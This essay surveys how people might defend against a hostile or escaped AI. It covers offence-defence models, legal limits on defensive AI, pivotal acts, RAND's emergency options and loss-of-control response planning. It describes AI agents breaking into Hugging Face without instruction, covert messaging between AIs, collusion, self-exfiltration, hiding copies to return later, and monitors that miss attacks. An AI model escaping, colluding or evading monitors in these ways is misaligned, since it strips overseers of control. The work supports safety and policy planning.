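*Why can't we just use a friendly AI to stop bad AIs?* finds some promise in LeCun's plan but notes that developers would have to align the defensive AI reliably, which they do not yet know how to do. The AI would then have to keep a strong strategic advantage over every unaligned rival. Whether it could do so depends partly on the "alignment tax", the performance or money that developers give up to make an AI safe, and partly on whether the relevant technologies favour attack. The plan therefore assumes that somebody solves alignment before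 a hostile AI is strong enough to win, that the defenders keep more resources than the attacker, and that defence is not much harder than attack.

LeCun sees little difficulty in alignment because he thinks people set an AI's goals. He argues that building in a drive to dominate would be stupid, since nobody would buy the product. His argument would hold if developers wrote down an AI's goals and the AI pursued exactly those. But today's developers train their systems by rewarding behaviour, and the result can surprise them. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face although nobody at the company had told them to. An AI can also seek power without a built-in drive to dominate, because more resources help with almost any goal.

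Even if most AIs are aligned, there may be fewer independent defenders than there seem to be. A handful of companies train the leading models, so millions of defenders might be copies of three or four systems and share their flaws. They might also cooperate with the AI they were supposed to stop. Barten and Martin consider work against such collusion important, and suggest cutting or monitoring communication between AIs, or finding a way to build AIs that will not collude. OpenAI's agents turned a service for software packages into a message board, which suggests that communication between AIs is harder to cut off than it might seem.

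Barten and Martin also want to use AI to copy the best available safety measures to less careful laboratories, academics and open-source projects. This would increase the share of AIs that are aligned, but it would not stop an owner who wants a dangerous AI.

### More spending on both sides

Political scientists have long argued about how to measure whether defence is harder than attack. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's deployed forces. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences, the balance is 3:1. This does not necessarily mean that the attacker would need $6 million to overcome $2 million of defences.

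Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show that this assumption can be badly wrong. They let *A* be the attacker's investment, *D* the defender's investment and *S* the attacker's success, measured in whatever way suits the conflict. A "contest success function" *F* gives the success that the attacker can expect:

E[*S*] = *F*(*A*, *D*)

They then increase *A* and *D* in a fixed ratio and see how *S* changes. Growth favours attack if *S* rises and defence if it falls. In the cases they study most closely, *S* rises at first and falls later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

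One of these cases is the search for "zero days", software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose that a system contains *N* flaws, that one unit of effort finds one flaw on average, and that the two sides search independently. The attacker finds min(*N*, *A*) flaws. The defender has missed any one of them with probability (*N* − min(*N*, *D*))/*N*, so the expected number of zero days is

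E[*S*] = min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, this gives:

| Flaws that each side finds | Zero days the attacker can expect |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | about 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | about 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 99 | about 1 |
| 100 | 0 |

When an attacker and a defender each find only a few flaws, they seldom find the same ones, so the defender's work hardly reduces the number the attacker can exploit. Once the defender has found more than half, the attacker starts to run out of flaws that the defender has missed. Better tools for finding flaws have the same effect as more effort on both sides. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect automated tools, other things being equal, to help attackers at first and defenders once the tools are good enough.

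Under the formula, even an attacker capable enough to find all 100 flaws is left with only 100 − *D* zero days, so a defender who has found every flaw is safe however intelligent the attacker is. But if the defender has found only 90, an attacker that finds ten can still expect one zero day, for a ninth of the defender's effort. A defender with several times the attacker's resources can therefore still lose if the attacker needs only one way in.

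Garfinkel and Dafoe also consider what happens if the assumptions are too simple. Automated tools might lead both sides to the same flaws, which would help the defender. New software brings new flaws, so defenders have to find them faster than programmers add them. In the formula, a flaw also becomes harmless once the defender has found it, but a water company that takes months to install an update remains vulnerable during that time.

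The same pattern appears in their model of a land invasion. A border has ten crossing points, each with room for one army per side, and the invader needs twice the defender's force to break through. If each side has two armies, the defender can put only a fifth of an army at each point. The invader sends a full army to each of two points, loses two-fifths of each army, and gets 1.2 armies through. If each side has five armies, the defender can put half an army at each point. The invader can still bring only one army to a point, and it loses that whole army destroying the defending force, so nothing gets through.

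According to Garfinkel and Dafoe, four conditions are together sufficient for growth to favour attack and then defence:

- A defender who fully covers a route can stop nearly every attack along it.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every route.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can find a route that the defender has covered poorly.
- The whole attack fails if it fails on every route, but achieves something if it gets through on any.

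Missile defence probably does not meet the condition that the defender can eventually cover every route. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of destroying its target and both sides fire the same number, about two missiles get through when each side fires ten, and about twenty when each fires a hundred. In theory a defender could fill the sky with interceptors, but they would get in each other's way, so growth on both sides seems to favour the attacker at every scale. Garfinkel and Dafoe are less sure that this holds for swarms of drones, which can hover, coordinate and each destroy several attackers in turn.

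A superintelligence might violate the same condition by finding new routes of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe distinguish increased investment from the invention of a new form of conflict, such as cyberattack, and their formulas cover only increased investment. A defender who has found all 100 flaws in a program gains little if the attacker switches to a weapon that nobody anticipated. The model therefore supports using aligned AI to protect software, where the list of flaws is long but finite, more strongly than using it to defend against attacks based on unknown science.

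Recent evidence does not show which half of the curve software is on. In August 2025 the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest between AI systems built to find and repair software flaws. The finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. That was a good result for defenders, though the systems failed to repair about a fifth of the planted flaws they found. The attack on Hugging Face a year later was also mixed evidence, since the company failed to prevent it but responded well. Applying the model requires knowing what share of flaws defenders have already found in important software, and neither case measures that.

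### Germs, code, persuasion and weapons

Barten and Martin speculatively rate biology and computer security as favouring the attacker. These ratings are part of a longer list, in which they also consider what AI could add to each kind of attack and defence.

| Kind of attack | Balance today | What AI could add for attackers | What AI could add for defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Strongly favours attack | New pathogens, designed quickly with the help of simulation | Rapid detection, vaccines made in many places |
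| Cyber | Moderately favours attack | Automatic discovery of flaws, AIs that copy themselves | Proofs that code is secure, automatic repairs |
| Propaganda aimed at the public | Unclear, perhaps favours attack | Disinformation in huge quantities | Tools that check claims and where they came from |
| Persuasion of individuals | Unclear | Arguments made to fit one person's weaknesses | AI advisers that warn of manipulation |
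| Physical | Depends on context | New weapons, drones without today's limits | Surveillance, faster response, defences such as lasers |

If winning in any one domain is enough for a takeover, the domain with the weakest defence matters most, and that is biology. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens for later research, but their conditions help explain why opinions differ. If each possible pathogen counts as a route of attack, vaccines can never cover every route, because an attacker can always design another pathogen. But filters could cover most routes, at a cost people could estimate, if the routes are instead the air in each building. Whether biology favours attack or defence would then depend on which kind of defence people buy.

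Barten and Martin also mention transmissible vaccines, which would spread from person to person like a disease. Such a vaccine could keep pace with a virus, which factory production cannot do, but it would also reach people who never agreed to take it. They list its legality and public acceptance among the main uncertainties, and an attacker who releases a virus doesn't have to consider either.

Barten and Martin ask whether an AI could persuade someone to abandon strong convictions, and whether a defensive AI could reliably protect them. A person who checks every message with an AI adviser might be safe from strangers, but the adviser could then manipulate that person more easily than any stranger could. The adviser would have to be even more trustworthy than an AI that repairs software, because advice about whom to believe is much harder to test than a software repair.

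They also discuss a less familiar defence, in which aligned AIs take the jobs and markets that a hostile AI would need to earn money and gain influence. Barten and Martin doubt this would work, because the world economy already fills profitable niches without encouragement from safety researchers. A hostile AI could also still make money through theft and other crimes, which law-abiding AIs would not commit, and it may need only a small income to take over.

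A more general objection to any list of verdicts is that no domain has a single balance. Garfinkel and Dafoe prefer to speak of "an" offence-defence balance rather than "the" balance, because the balance depends on the attacker's objective, the form of conflict and the actors. In the example with 100 software flaws, when each side finds 90, the attacker can expect nine zero days. Nine is enough for a thief who needs one way into one bank, but too few for an attacker who needs a separate flaw for each of fifty power companies. A measure can also improve one balance while making another worse. A country that protects its own people against a disease is safer from attack, but it could also release the disease with less fear of the consequences.

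This objection is right, but the question still has meaning, so anyone who claims that AI favours defence should say what the attacker is trying to do. If an AI is trying to take over, its goal is fairly clear, even though its method is not.

### What the law allows a defender to do

A hostile AI can copy itself to any server it can break into, hire people with stolen money, manipulate officials, and gather resources without permission. An aligned AI does what its owners want, and its owners have to obey the law. Barten and Martin consider this a major disadvantage for the defender. They add that the more powerful an AI was, the more strongly the public would react to it breaking the law. In an extreme case, the reaction could be so strong that a defensive AI would have to take over the world itself before it could break even minor laws.

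One proposal describes five legal forms that a defensive AI could take, each based on an existing institution. A private security company may protect its clients' systems but has few legal options outside them. A police AI has wider powers, but it can act only on its own state's territory and only after somebody has broken the law. An army can act abroad under the law of war, though normally not against its own country's citizens, and the other side may treat its actions as an act of war. A security service can work in secret at home or abroad, but risks a similar escalation if it is discovered. A "sovereign" AI takes over the functions of a state or closely advises its leader, and may do whatever the constitution allows.

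Suppose an AI running on servers in Brazil shuts down hospitals in Canada, and its owner lives in Singapore and denies everything. A security company can clean up the hospitals' machines, but not the servers in Brazil. Canadian police can investigate the crime but have no authority over those servers, and Brazilian police, who do, may have to wait for a formal request. The Canadian army could attack the servers but would risk a conflict with Brazil. These limits exist for good reasons, but the AI could use the delay they cause to copy itself to a fourth country.

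A police AI also could not stop an AI that gained power legally, for instance by persuading voters or ministers. The sovereign would have enough power, but appointing one comes close to the takeover it is meant to prevent. Barten and Martin say the other four would have to be reliably aligned with the country's political leaders. A sovereign that did not answer to those leaders might need its own democratic mandate, and Barten and Martin are unsure whether people would accept that.

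An owner who has lost control of a hostile AI can give defenders permission to stop it. But some owners may want their AI to take over, and others, like OpenAI's staff before the attack on Hugging Face, may not realise it is dangerous. If the owner refuses, Barten and Martin think perhaps only an official police AI could lawfully intervene, and only once the hostile AI had broken the law.

Some authors conclude that aligned AI changes little before a dangerous AI starts to act. A government with enough political support can already block an AI project, and without that support a law-abiding AI could not block it either. Once the dangerous AI starts acting, aligned AI could help more, because lawful defences might make a takeover harder.

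The law also helps defenders. Barten and Martin point out that a defensive AI may have legal access to money, workers, communication channels, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. This is the best argument for LeCun's comparison with police, who obey laws that criminals ignore but still catch many of them, partly because banks hand over records and witnesses answer questions. A hostile AI would have to do most of its business in secret, and anyone it hired could report it.

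Governments can also loosen the laws on defensive AI. Barten and Martin think that looser laws could themselves threaten citizens or make their lives worse, and would be hard to pass unless the public understood the danger. However, parliaments do act quickly in wars and epidemics, so the legal disadvantage may be temporary.

Delay does more harm the faster the attacker grows. Suppose a hostile AI starts with 1% of the defenders' resources and doubles them every month by theft, while the defenders double theirs every year by lawful business. The AI catches up in a little over seven months. If the defenders can lengthen its doubling time to a year from the start, it stays at 1% of their resources. Their initial advantage is therefore valuable mainly if they use it early, but that is also when they are least likely to agree that there is an emergency.

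### Careless developers and pivotal acts

If a careful developer builds an aligned AGI, a careless developer can still build an out-of-control one later. In an October 2022 forum post, Steven Byrnes argues that the careful developer may be unable to protect the world from the second AGI without doing something drastic.

The argument against this strategy is that some kinds of damage are much easier to cause than to prevent, so an out-of-control AGI could do terrible harm even if it were no more capable than the aligned one. Developers careful enough to align an AGI are also likely to be careful in how they use it. They will obey the law, keep people involved in its decisions, and refuse plans that look aggressive or that they do not understand. An AGI that has escaped from a careless developer has none of these restrictions.

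In a comment under Barten and Martin's post, Seth Herd recommends Byrnes mainly for his discussion of nuclear weapons, which Herd calls "the gun humanity has pointed at its own head". A hostile AI that can provoke a nuclear war does not need to build any weapons. An aligned AI can advise governments to make their missiles safer, but it cannot lawfully make the changes itself.

Every new careless project would also renew the danger. Defenders with a 95% chance of defeating each out-of-control AGI would have only about a 36% chance of defeating twenty in a row. The defenders might improve with practice, but the AIs would improve too, and the knowledge needed to build one would spread. Some authors therefore want the first aligned AI to prevent others from being built.

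A "pivotal act" is a single action that changes the situation so much that the next careless developer no longer endangers humanity. Yudkowsky's standard example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips on which developers train AI. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* quotes his argument that people cannot solve the problem themselves, because others of roughly equal ability do not want them to solve it, so they have to rely on an AI that can do things they could not work out how to do. He does not think milder proposals, such as better public debate, would stop a company from destroying the world six months later.

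Byrnes identifies a real weakness in plans that depend on everyone's cooperation, but acting on his argument would require great trust in a new machine. An AI that could destroy every advanced chip in the world could probably also take over, and its makers would find out whether they had aligned it correctly only after they had let it act. If it obeyed them, they would have power over everyone else's technology that nobody could easily contest, which is close to a takeover. Destroying the chips would also be illegal in almost every country, so the careful developers in Byrnes's argument are the least likely to attempt it.

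Even planning a pivotal act could do harm. A company that expects a rival to destroy its data centres has a reason to build its own AI faster, hide its work and strike first. The company with the plan would also find it harder to work with governments or share safety research.

*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* questions Yudkowsky's view that an AI should carry out such a forceful intervention. It suggests that many people and institutions could bring about the same change through separate acts. For example, a developer with early evidence of dangerous abilities could show it to governments, which can inspect laboratories and close them lawfully. This approach depends much less on the AI and much more on politics, and it works only if the evidence arrives before the catastrophe and officials believe it. Yudkowsky's supporters can fairly say that this is a lot to hope for, but their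 own plan requires a company to solve alignment well enough to trust an AI with a worldwide attack.

Herd is also pessimistic about relying on defence for long. In the same exchange with Barten and Martin, he says his essays conclude that the only strategy likely to work in the long term is nonproliferation (keeping AGI out of more hands) or a benevolent takeover. This fits his view of defensive AI as a stopgap that would give months to years of protection against an AGI but little against an ASI.

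The distinction fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's conditions. An AI of roughly human ability would mostly use known routes, and a larger number of similar AIs with legal access to money and hardware could watch those routes and close many of them. A superintelligence could open new ones, for instance by moving factories underground or into space, where the defenders might not see them until it was too late. An aligned superintelligence might match it if the defenders had one and started in time, but people could hardly supervise the contest or tell who was winning.

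How long defensive AI works as a stopgap also depends on what the defenders do with their own systems. If AGIs can do most of the research needed to build a superintelligence, every company with an aligned AGI will be tempted to use it for that research instead of defense. The stopgap would last years only if the defenders slowed their own progress as well as the attacker's.

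## Emergency measures against an AI that has already spread

If every earlier defence has failed, copies of a hostile AI may be running on computers in dozens of countries. In his RAND paper of November 2025, Vermeer asks what the United States could then do quickly and alone. He assumes that the AI has spread around the world or soon will, that it is an imminent and catastrophic threat to people and the US government, and that it may be able to keep running without human help. Authorities facing such an AI would accept great damage to stop it. Vermeer chose three options that might reach the whole world without lengthy negotiations: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions, a shutdown of the internet, and specialised AIs that attack the rogue one.

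### Nuclear explosions in space

A nuclear weapon that explodes far above the ground produces a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), which sends sudden voltages through wires and circuits below. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* recalls an American test in 1962 in which a hydrogen bomb 250 miles above the Pacific knocked out streetlights and telephone service in Hawaii. A government might use the same effect to destroy the computers an AI runs on without bombing the cities around them. Vermeer thinks this could work only if four assumptions hold:

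1. The pulse would damage enough of the electronics.
2. The United States has enough suitable weapons and can deliver them.
3. The attack would hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to survive and fight back.
4. Other nuclear powers would not respond with their own weapons.

How much equipment an electromagnetic pulse would destroy is very uncertain. At its strongest, the pulse produces a field of about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a wire one centimetre long and destroy small components connected to it. But a building with metal walls and no windows weakens the field about tenfold, which would reduce those 500 volts to 50. Masonry and concrete also give some protection, and many modern devices have built-in safeguards against static electricity. Large data centres, the most obvious targets, may be among the better-shielded buildings. Vermeer sees no practical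 way to find out how much equipment would survive, other than setting off a real pulse.

Each explosion also covers less ground than one might expect. A higher explosion reaches a wider area, but with a weaker field. Vermeer estimates that a single detonation would produce a strong effect over about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of South Korea. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

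0.1 × 150,000,000 / 100,000 = 150 detonations

The mainland United States alone would need roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Explosions over the same region would also need pauses between them, because the atmosphere needs time to recover before it can produce another strong pulse, and Vermeer does not know how long that takes.

A tenth of the land might be enough if the authorities knew which tenth the AI was using. But then, as Vermeer points out, they could cut the power to those places instead and do far less damage. The option is intended for cases where they don't know where the AI is, and in those cases they would need to cover much more of the Earth, which would take more weapons.

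As for the third assumption, long wires pick up more of the pulse than short ones, so power lines are more vulnerable than a computer inside a concrete building. An attack might black out whole countries while many of the AI's machines kept running on their own generators. People would lose electricity, communications and computing just when they needed them to fight an opponent that might have robots shielded from the pulse or backup copies of itself.

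The fourth assumption may be the hardest to satisfy. The United States would be using nuclear weapons to cripple other countries' infrastructure, and the launch would look exactly like a surprise nuclear attack to those countries. American leaders could explain the launch beforehand, but that would require the international talks this option was supposed to avoid. Other countries also might not believe them, since an aggressor would claim peaceful intentions too. Vermeer concludes that HEMP may not be a viable option, which seems right.

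### Shutting down the internet

An AI that has spread to many machines could use the internet to copy itself further and coordinate its existing copies. Shutting down the internet would make both harder, but the internet was designed to keep working when parts of it fail. If one route fails, traffic can usually take another. Vermeer cites one count of more than 1,000 active exchange points, the buildings where separate networks connect, and another of more than 1,500. There are also more than 600 active or planned submarine cables.

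A small number of exchange points carry much of the internet's traffic, so governments could cause severe disruption without closing them all. But Vermeer thinks it would be physically impossible to disconnect the whole internet in time to matter. That would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites in many countries, and even then satellites, private cables and connections within each country would still work. Other measures would interfere with the systems that direct traffic or turn website names into numerical addresses. These might work faster, but they would require control of many organisations at once, some of them abroad. They might also hinder people more than the AI, which could store numerical addresses or find its own routes through machines it controlled.

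A partial shutdown would still slow the AI down, but it would affect copying much more than coordination. Suppose that one copy of the AI takes up a terabyte, and that copies coordinate by sending messages of 1,000 characters. Ignoring delays along the way, the times would be:

| Speed of the connection | Time to send a copy | Time to send a message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | about 2 hours | less than a hundredth of a millisecond |
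| 10 megabits per second | about 9 days | less than a millisecond |
| 10 kilobits per second | about 25 years | less than a second |

A badly damaged internet might therefore keep the AI from moving to new machines while existing copies went on planning together.

Even a complete shutdown of the internet would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and delete its copies without using the internet to organise the work. The AI could probably wait longer than they could, because they would lose much of what the internet supports, including banking, emergency services, traffic control and the control systems of power and water companies. Vermeer expects massive economic harm and serious harm to people's welfare unless they have prepared beforehand.

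### Digital vermin and hunter/killer AI

Vermeer uses "AI tool" to mean a narrow AI whose makers have removed or restricted its ability to act on its own. He thinks such tools are more likely to work than a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse or an internet shutdown, although nobody has built them and he calls them highly speculative.

Vermeer credits his RAND colleague Edward Geist with the idea of *digital vermin*, programs that would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power a rogue AI needs. They could do this without recognising the AI, but they would have to break into machines it already occupied and change themselves quickly enough to survive its counterattacks. Ideally they would have a kill switch so that people could get their computers back afterwards, but Vermeer treats it as optional because the AI might discover it and use it against the vermin.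 People might therefore have to release a self-modifying program that they had no way to stop. Vox compares this to the cane toads that Australians introduced in the 1930s to control beetles, which did little to the beetles and killed many other animals.

A *hunter/killer AI* would search for the rogue AI on each machine and delete it. It would have to defeat an adaptable opponent while remaining under human control, and Vermeer suspects that these requirements may be incompatible. If the hunter needs permission before it enters each computer, the rogue AI can move while the hunter waits. If its makers remove that restriction, they have created another powerful AI that breaks into computers around the world without supervision.

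Vermeer suggests that superior resources might resolve the conflict. A rogue AI may have to steal computing power from scattered devices, while the AI hunting it could use entire data centres. That might make up for the restrictions on the hunter. This is plausible if the rogue AI has roughly human ability and has just escaped, but much less so if it has had months to earn money and take over data centres of its own. Nate Soares told Vox that he broadly agreed with Vermeer's conclusions but was even more sceptical of using AI to keep AI in check.

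The hunter also has to be very thorough. If there are 10,000 copies of the AI and the hunter has a 99.9% chance of deleting each one, about ten will survive on average. The chance that none survive is 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000. If ten survivors doubled their number every 12 hours, there would be about 10,000 copies again after five days.

Authors also disagree about when to use such a hunter. Vermeer's example of a layered strategy starts with AI tools, then restricts the internet, and keeps HEMP as a last resort. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, would generally cut off the AI's networks, computers or power first, because that can hinder it immediately, and use hunters later to remove what remains. Gruetzemacher, who peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper, seems right about the urgency, but a hunter that spreads through the internet can't reach its targets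 once the internet is down. People could install hunters on important machines in advance, though that would give the rogue AI time to study them.

### What Vermeer left out

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work against an AI that has spread worldwide. If a malevolent AI did spread around the world, he told Vox, "We have only bad options left to us." He argues that because the available remedies are so poor, it is even more important to prevent such an AI from getting loose. He also concludes that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, since they will not have time to start during one, and he told Vox that a loss of control is likely enough to prepare for.

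Vermeer's conclusions depend partly on how he chose the options. He considered only technical measures that could have global reach and be carried out by one country at short notice. That excluded cutting power to data centres, isolating parts of a network, and trying to deter, coerce or persuade the AI. He also set aside missile strikes on infrastructure and high-powered microwave weapons because they would be hard to use on a global scale. He says that many of the measures he left out are probably critical to an overall strategy. His paper is therefore strong evidence against waiting until the AI is everywhere and then acting alone, but it provides much less evidence about what several governments could do on the first day.

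### Preparing for a loss of control

Somebody has to notice that first day and know what to do about it. RAND had published advice on this in July 2025, four months before Vermeer's paper. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, define a loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. They describe problems at three stages:

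| Stage | What is missing | What Somani and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Agreement on which abilities and warning signs matter; enough independent checks on developers' own tests | A shared definition and criteria, better standard tests, and information sharing that includes tracking computing resources |
| Escalation | A clear threshold at which an incident becomes an emergency | Procedures that developers rehearse, protection for whistleblowers, international coordination, and possibly mandatory reporting |
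| Containment | Safeguards that go beyond ordinary computer security | Fast and flexible measures prepared in advance, more research on containment, and better protection of model weights |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI, and anyone who obtains them can run a copy. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. The missing threshold therefore matters, because without one, staff have to decide during the incident whether it is serious enough to justify an expensive shutdown, and they have good reason to hope it isn't.

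Governments have adopted some of these ideas, sometimes before RAND recommended them. In February 2025 China released a National Emergency Response Plan that, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that loss of control also appears in California's Senate Bill 53, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced by two US senators. But Apollo also says that policymakers still had no shared, usable understanding of the term in November 2025, which means the first item on RAND's list was unfinished.

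Reporting rules like California's are far from an emergency response. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or warn an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Fifteen days is reasonable for learning from an incident but far too long if officials are supposed to help stop one, since the whole attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days.

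*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examined the US federal government's readiness for three scenarios, one of which was loss of control. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, says the government's AI Action Plan lays an ambitious foundation but calls it "a high-level blueprint" that leaves gaps in coverage and questions about who has authority. After the escapes of 2026, *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), published on the website of US Representative Ted Lieu, called for stronger action.

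European officials have begun to practise for AI emergencies. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in each of which fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet members. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. They resemble the American exercises that Smith and colleagues described in 2025. Such exercises do not give anyone the power to order a shutdown, though they may reveal that no participant has it.

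According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI uses an AI to monitor its agents' written reasoning and alert staff to apparent danger. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This is an improvement on June 2026, when staff who investigated an alert advised that the run could continue. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, but it made this claim when it already knew the details of the attack.

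A 30-minute rule also has no effect until the monitor detects a problem. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials. The monitor missed the same half of the attacks in every trial and caught only eight every time. The attacks were designed for the test, so the results do not show how often the monitor would miss ordinary misbehaviour, but a hostile AI would presumably also design its attacks with care.

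### Stopping the AI while it is still in one place

Gruetzemacher develops the local measures that Vermeer left out. He describes a "self-exfiltration window", the short period after a capable AI escapes human control when it still depends on computers that people can identify and has not yet set up backups elsewhere. Cutting the power to a building might then be enough to stop it.

The time available for emergency measures depends on how fast the AI spreads. If it starts on one machine and doubles the number it controls every 12 hours, it will have four after a day, 64 after three days and about 16,000 after a week. At that rate, a delay of half an hour hardly matters, but a delay of a week does. Growth might be slower in practice because large AIs need powerful hardware. Gruetzemacher, however, thinks an AI that had left its first data centre would probably be in many places, so authorities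 are unlikely ever to need to close just two or three.

He sorts responses by how much they disrupt. Class 0 measures affect no more than a single facility. Class 1 measures restrict data centres, networks or robots on a larger scale. Class 2 measures shut down power and production, and could disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. For accidents, such as AI systems that interact too quickly for people to intervene, he recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading after a sudden fall in prices. He thinks developers and governments could install many of these now with little political difficulty. Against a hostile AI, he wants officials to escalate deliberately and to maintain each measure until they have verified that the threat is gone.

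Gruetzemacher suggests that the threshold for each class should be roughly the damage that the measures themselves would cause. This would keep people from doing more harm than the AI, but taken literally, it would make them wait too long. An escaped AI may cause little damage while it is copying itself, and by the time the damage is as great as that of a national shutdown, a national shutdown may no longer work. The decision should depend on the damage people expect if they do nothing. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *e* the chance that the measure stops the AI, *L* the loss if nobody stops it, and *C* the cost of the measure. The measure is then worth taking if

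*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the loss would be $10 trillion. Pausing one data centre for a day might cost $10 million and have a 50% chance of working if staff act early. The pause would be justified if the chance that the alarm was real were above about two in a million. A late worldwide internet shutdown might cost $1 trillion and have a 10% chance of working, so it would only break even if the authorities were certain of the threat. If the loss were ten times greater, the shutdown would be justified if the chance of a real threat were above 10%. But the gap between the two cases is so large that it would remain even if the numbers changed considerably. Early action can therefore be justified on weak evidence, while late action requires strong evidence and probably won't work as well.

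The calculation leaves out the effects of frequent alarms. A developer that paused its data centre whenever its suspicion reached two in a million would seldom run it, and its staff would soon find ways to avoid the alarms. A rival without such a rule would get ahead. These problems are one reason to make pauses as short and cheap as possible, and to have governments require them of every company.

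Early action also depends on detecting an incident and verifying that the alarm is real, both of which Gruetzemacher leaves outside the scope of his paper. He suggests that catastrophic incidents might be easier to detect than minor ones, but that seems doubtful for a patient AI. In Barten and Martin's slow scenario, companies and armies give the AI its position over several years, so no escape sets off an alarm. By the time people become suspicious, the AI may already be running hospitals and power grids, and switching it off would no longer be a local measure. The case for acting early is therefore much stronger against a sudden breakout than against an AI that people have gradually given control.

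If an AI in one country has copied itself to servers in another, local authorities in both have to act at about the same time. Gruetzemacher names international coordination as one of the largest gaps in his own framework. Without it, he says, a country could manage a widely distributed incident only by violating other countries' sovereignty. Agreements made beforehand could help, for instance by naming an official in each country who can isolate a data centre at another country's request. They would have to cover most countries with suitable computers, but not necessarily all, since even partial coverage would leave the AI fewer places to run.

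A kill switch can itself become a target. Gruetzemacher wants circuit breakers to disconnect the system if anyone tampers with them. That is the right choice for a data centre, but in a power grid it would let an attacker cause a blackout by tampering with the breakers. He also proposes that people keep physical control of large power systems and that restarting one should require two people on site. This would make it harder for an AI to turn the power back on, but would also prolong any blackout the AI caused. Regular tests of the switches would at least show whether power can be restored after a shutdown.

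An AI could return even after a successful shutdown. Gruetzemacher imagines one that has hidden pieces of itself on home devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and reassembles it when people start to lift the restrictions. The AI would then know how they had defeated it. OpenAI had a mild version of this problem when a different model used material that the Hugging Face attackers had left behind. Gruetzemacher thinks the surest remedy would be to leave some restrictions in place indefinitely or replace the affected equipment, but he doubts that governments would do either unless the damage had been almost existential.

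He therefore argues for making shutdowns easier to survive. If hospitals, food suppliers and water companies can manage for several weeks without the internet, the cost *C* falls, and leaders can justify a shutdown on weaker evidence and keep it going longer. The same preparations would help after a solar storm or a cyberattack by people, so people can support them without agreeing about superintelligence. Gruetzemacher thinks food is probably the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe. He says no state has acted on their work, however.

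## Deterring a superintelligence or making a deal with it

People might survive a hostile AI that they could not defeat, if it would lose more than it gained by attacking them. Vermeer left deterrence and persuasion out of his emergency options, and most pessimists assume that an ASI would take whatever it wanted. A few authors have asked what a selfish AI would choose. In their models, the AI does not need to care about people as long as they keep some influence over what it gains and loses, but it is doubtful how long they could do so.

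### Stealing, skimming and taxing

The economist Thompson (2026) makes the most optimistic case in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*. Thompson imagines an ASI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible and doesn't care about human welfare. It needs zinc that people own, and stealing the zinc is cheaper than buying it. Thompson then removes people's protections in this scenario one at a time.

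At first, governments can still punish the AI, but they will do so only if recovering the zinc and punishing the AI costs less than tolerating the theft. If a theft does $10 million of damage and punishing it costs $4 million, the threat is believable, and the AI buys its zinc as long as the punishment would leave it worse off than honest trade. If punishing it costs $15 million, people will tolerate the theft, and the AI can predict this.

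Next, the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals elsewhere. If it takes everything, people move some of their production to a rival that takes less. It may therefore prefer to "skim", taking only as much as people will tolerate without leaving. Let *S* be what it gets in the first year by taking everything, *s* what it gets in each later year once people have left, and *T* what it can skim every year. Let *δ* be the value it places today on a unit of zinc next year, between 0 and 1. Skimming is at least as good as stealing if

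*δ* × (*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

Suppose *S* is 100, *s* is 10 and *T* is 40. The AI then skims if *δ* is at least 0.67. If *δ* is 0.9, skimming forever is worth 400 to the AI and stealing is worth 190. If *δ* is 0.5, skimming forever is worth 80 and stealing is worth 110, so the AI steals.

In the third case there are no rivals and nobody can flee. The same inequality applies, but now *s* is low because people who have lost everything have little reason or ability to produce more. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a secure monopoly on theft has an "encompassing interest" in his subjects' prosperity. An AI in this position would tax people and might commit to a fixed tax schedule to encourage them to invest. Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery, where a patient slave-owner would provide food, healthcare and education if these increased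 what the slaves produced over time.

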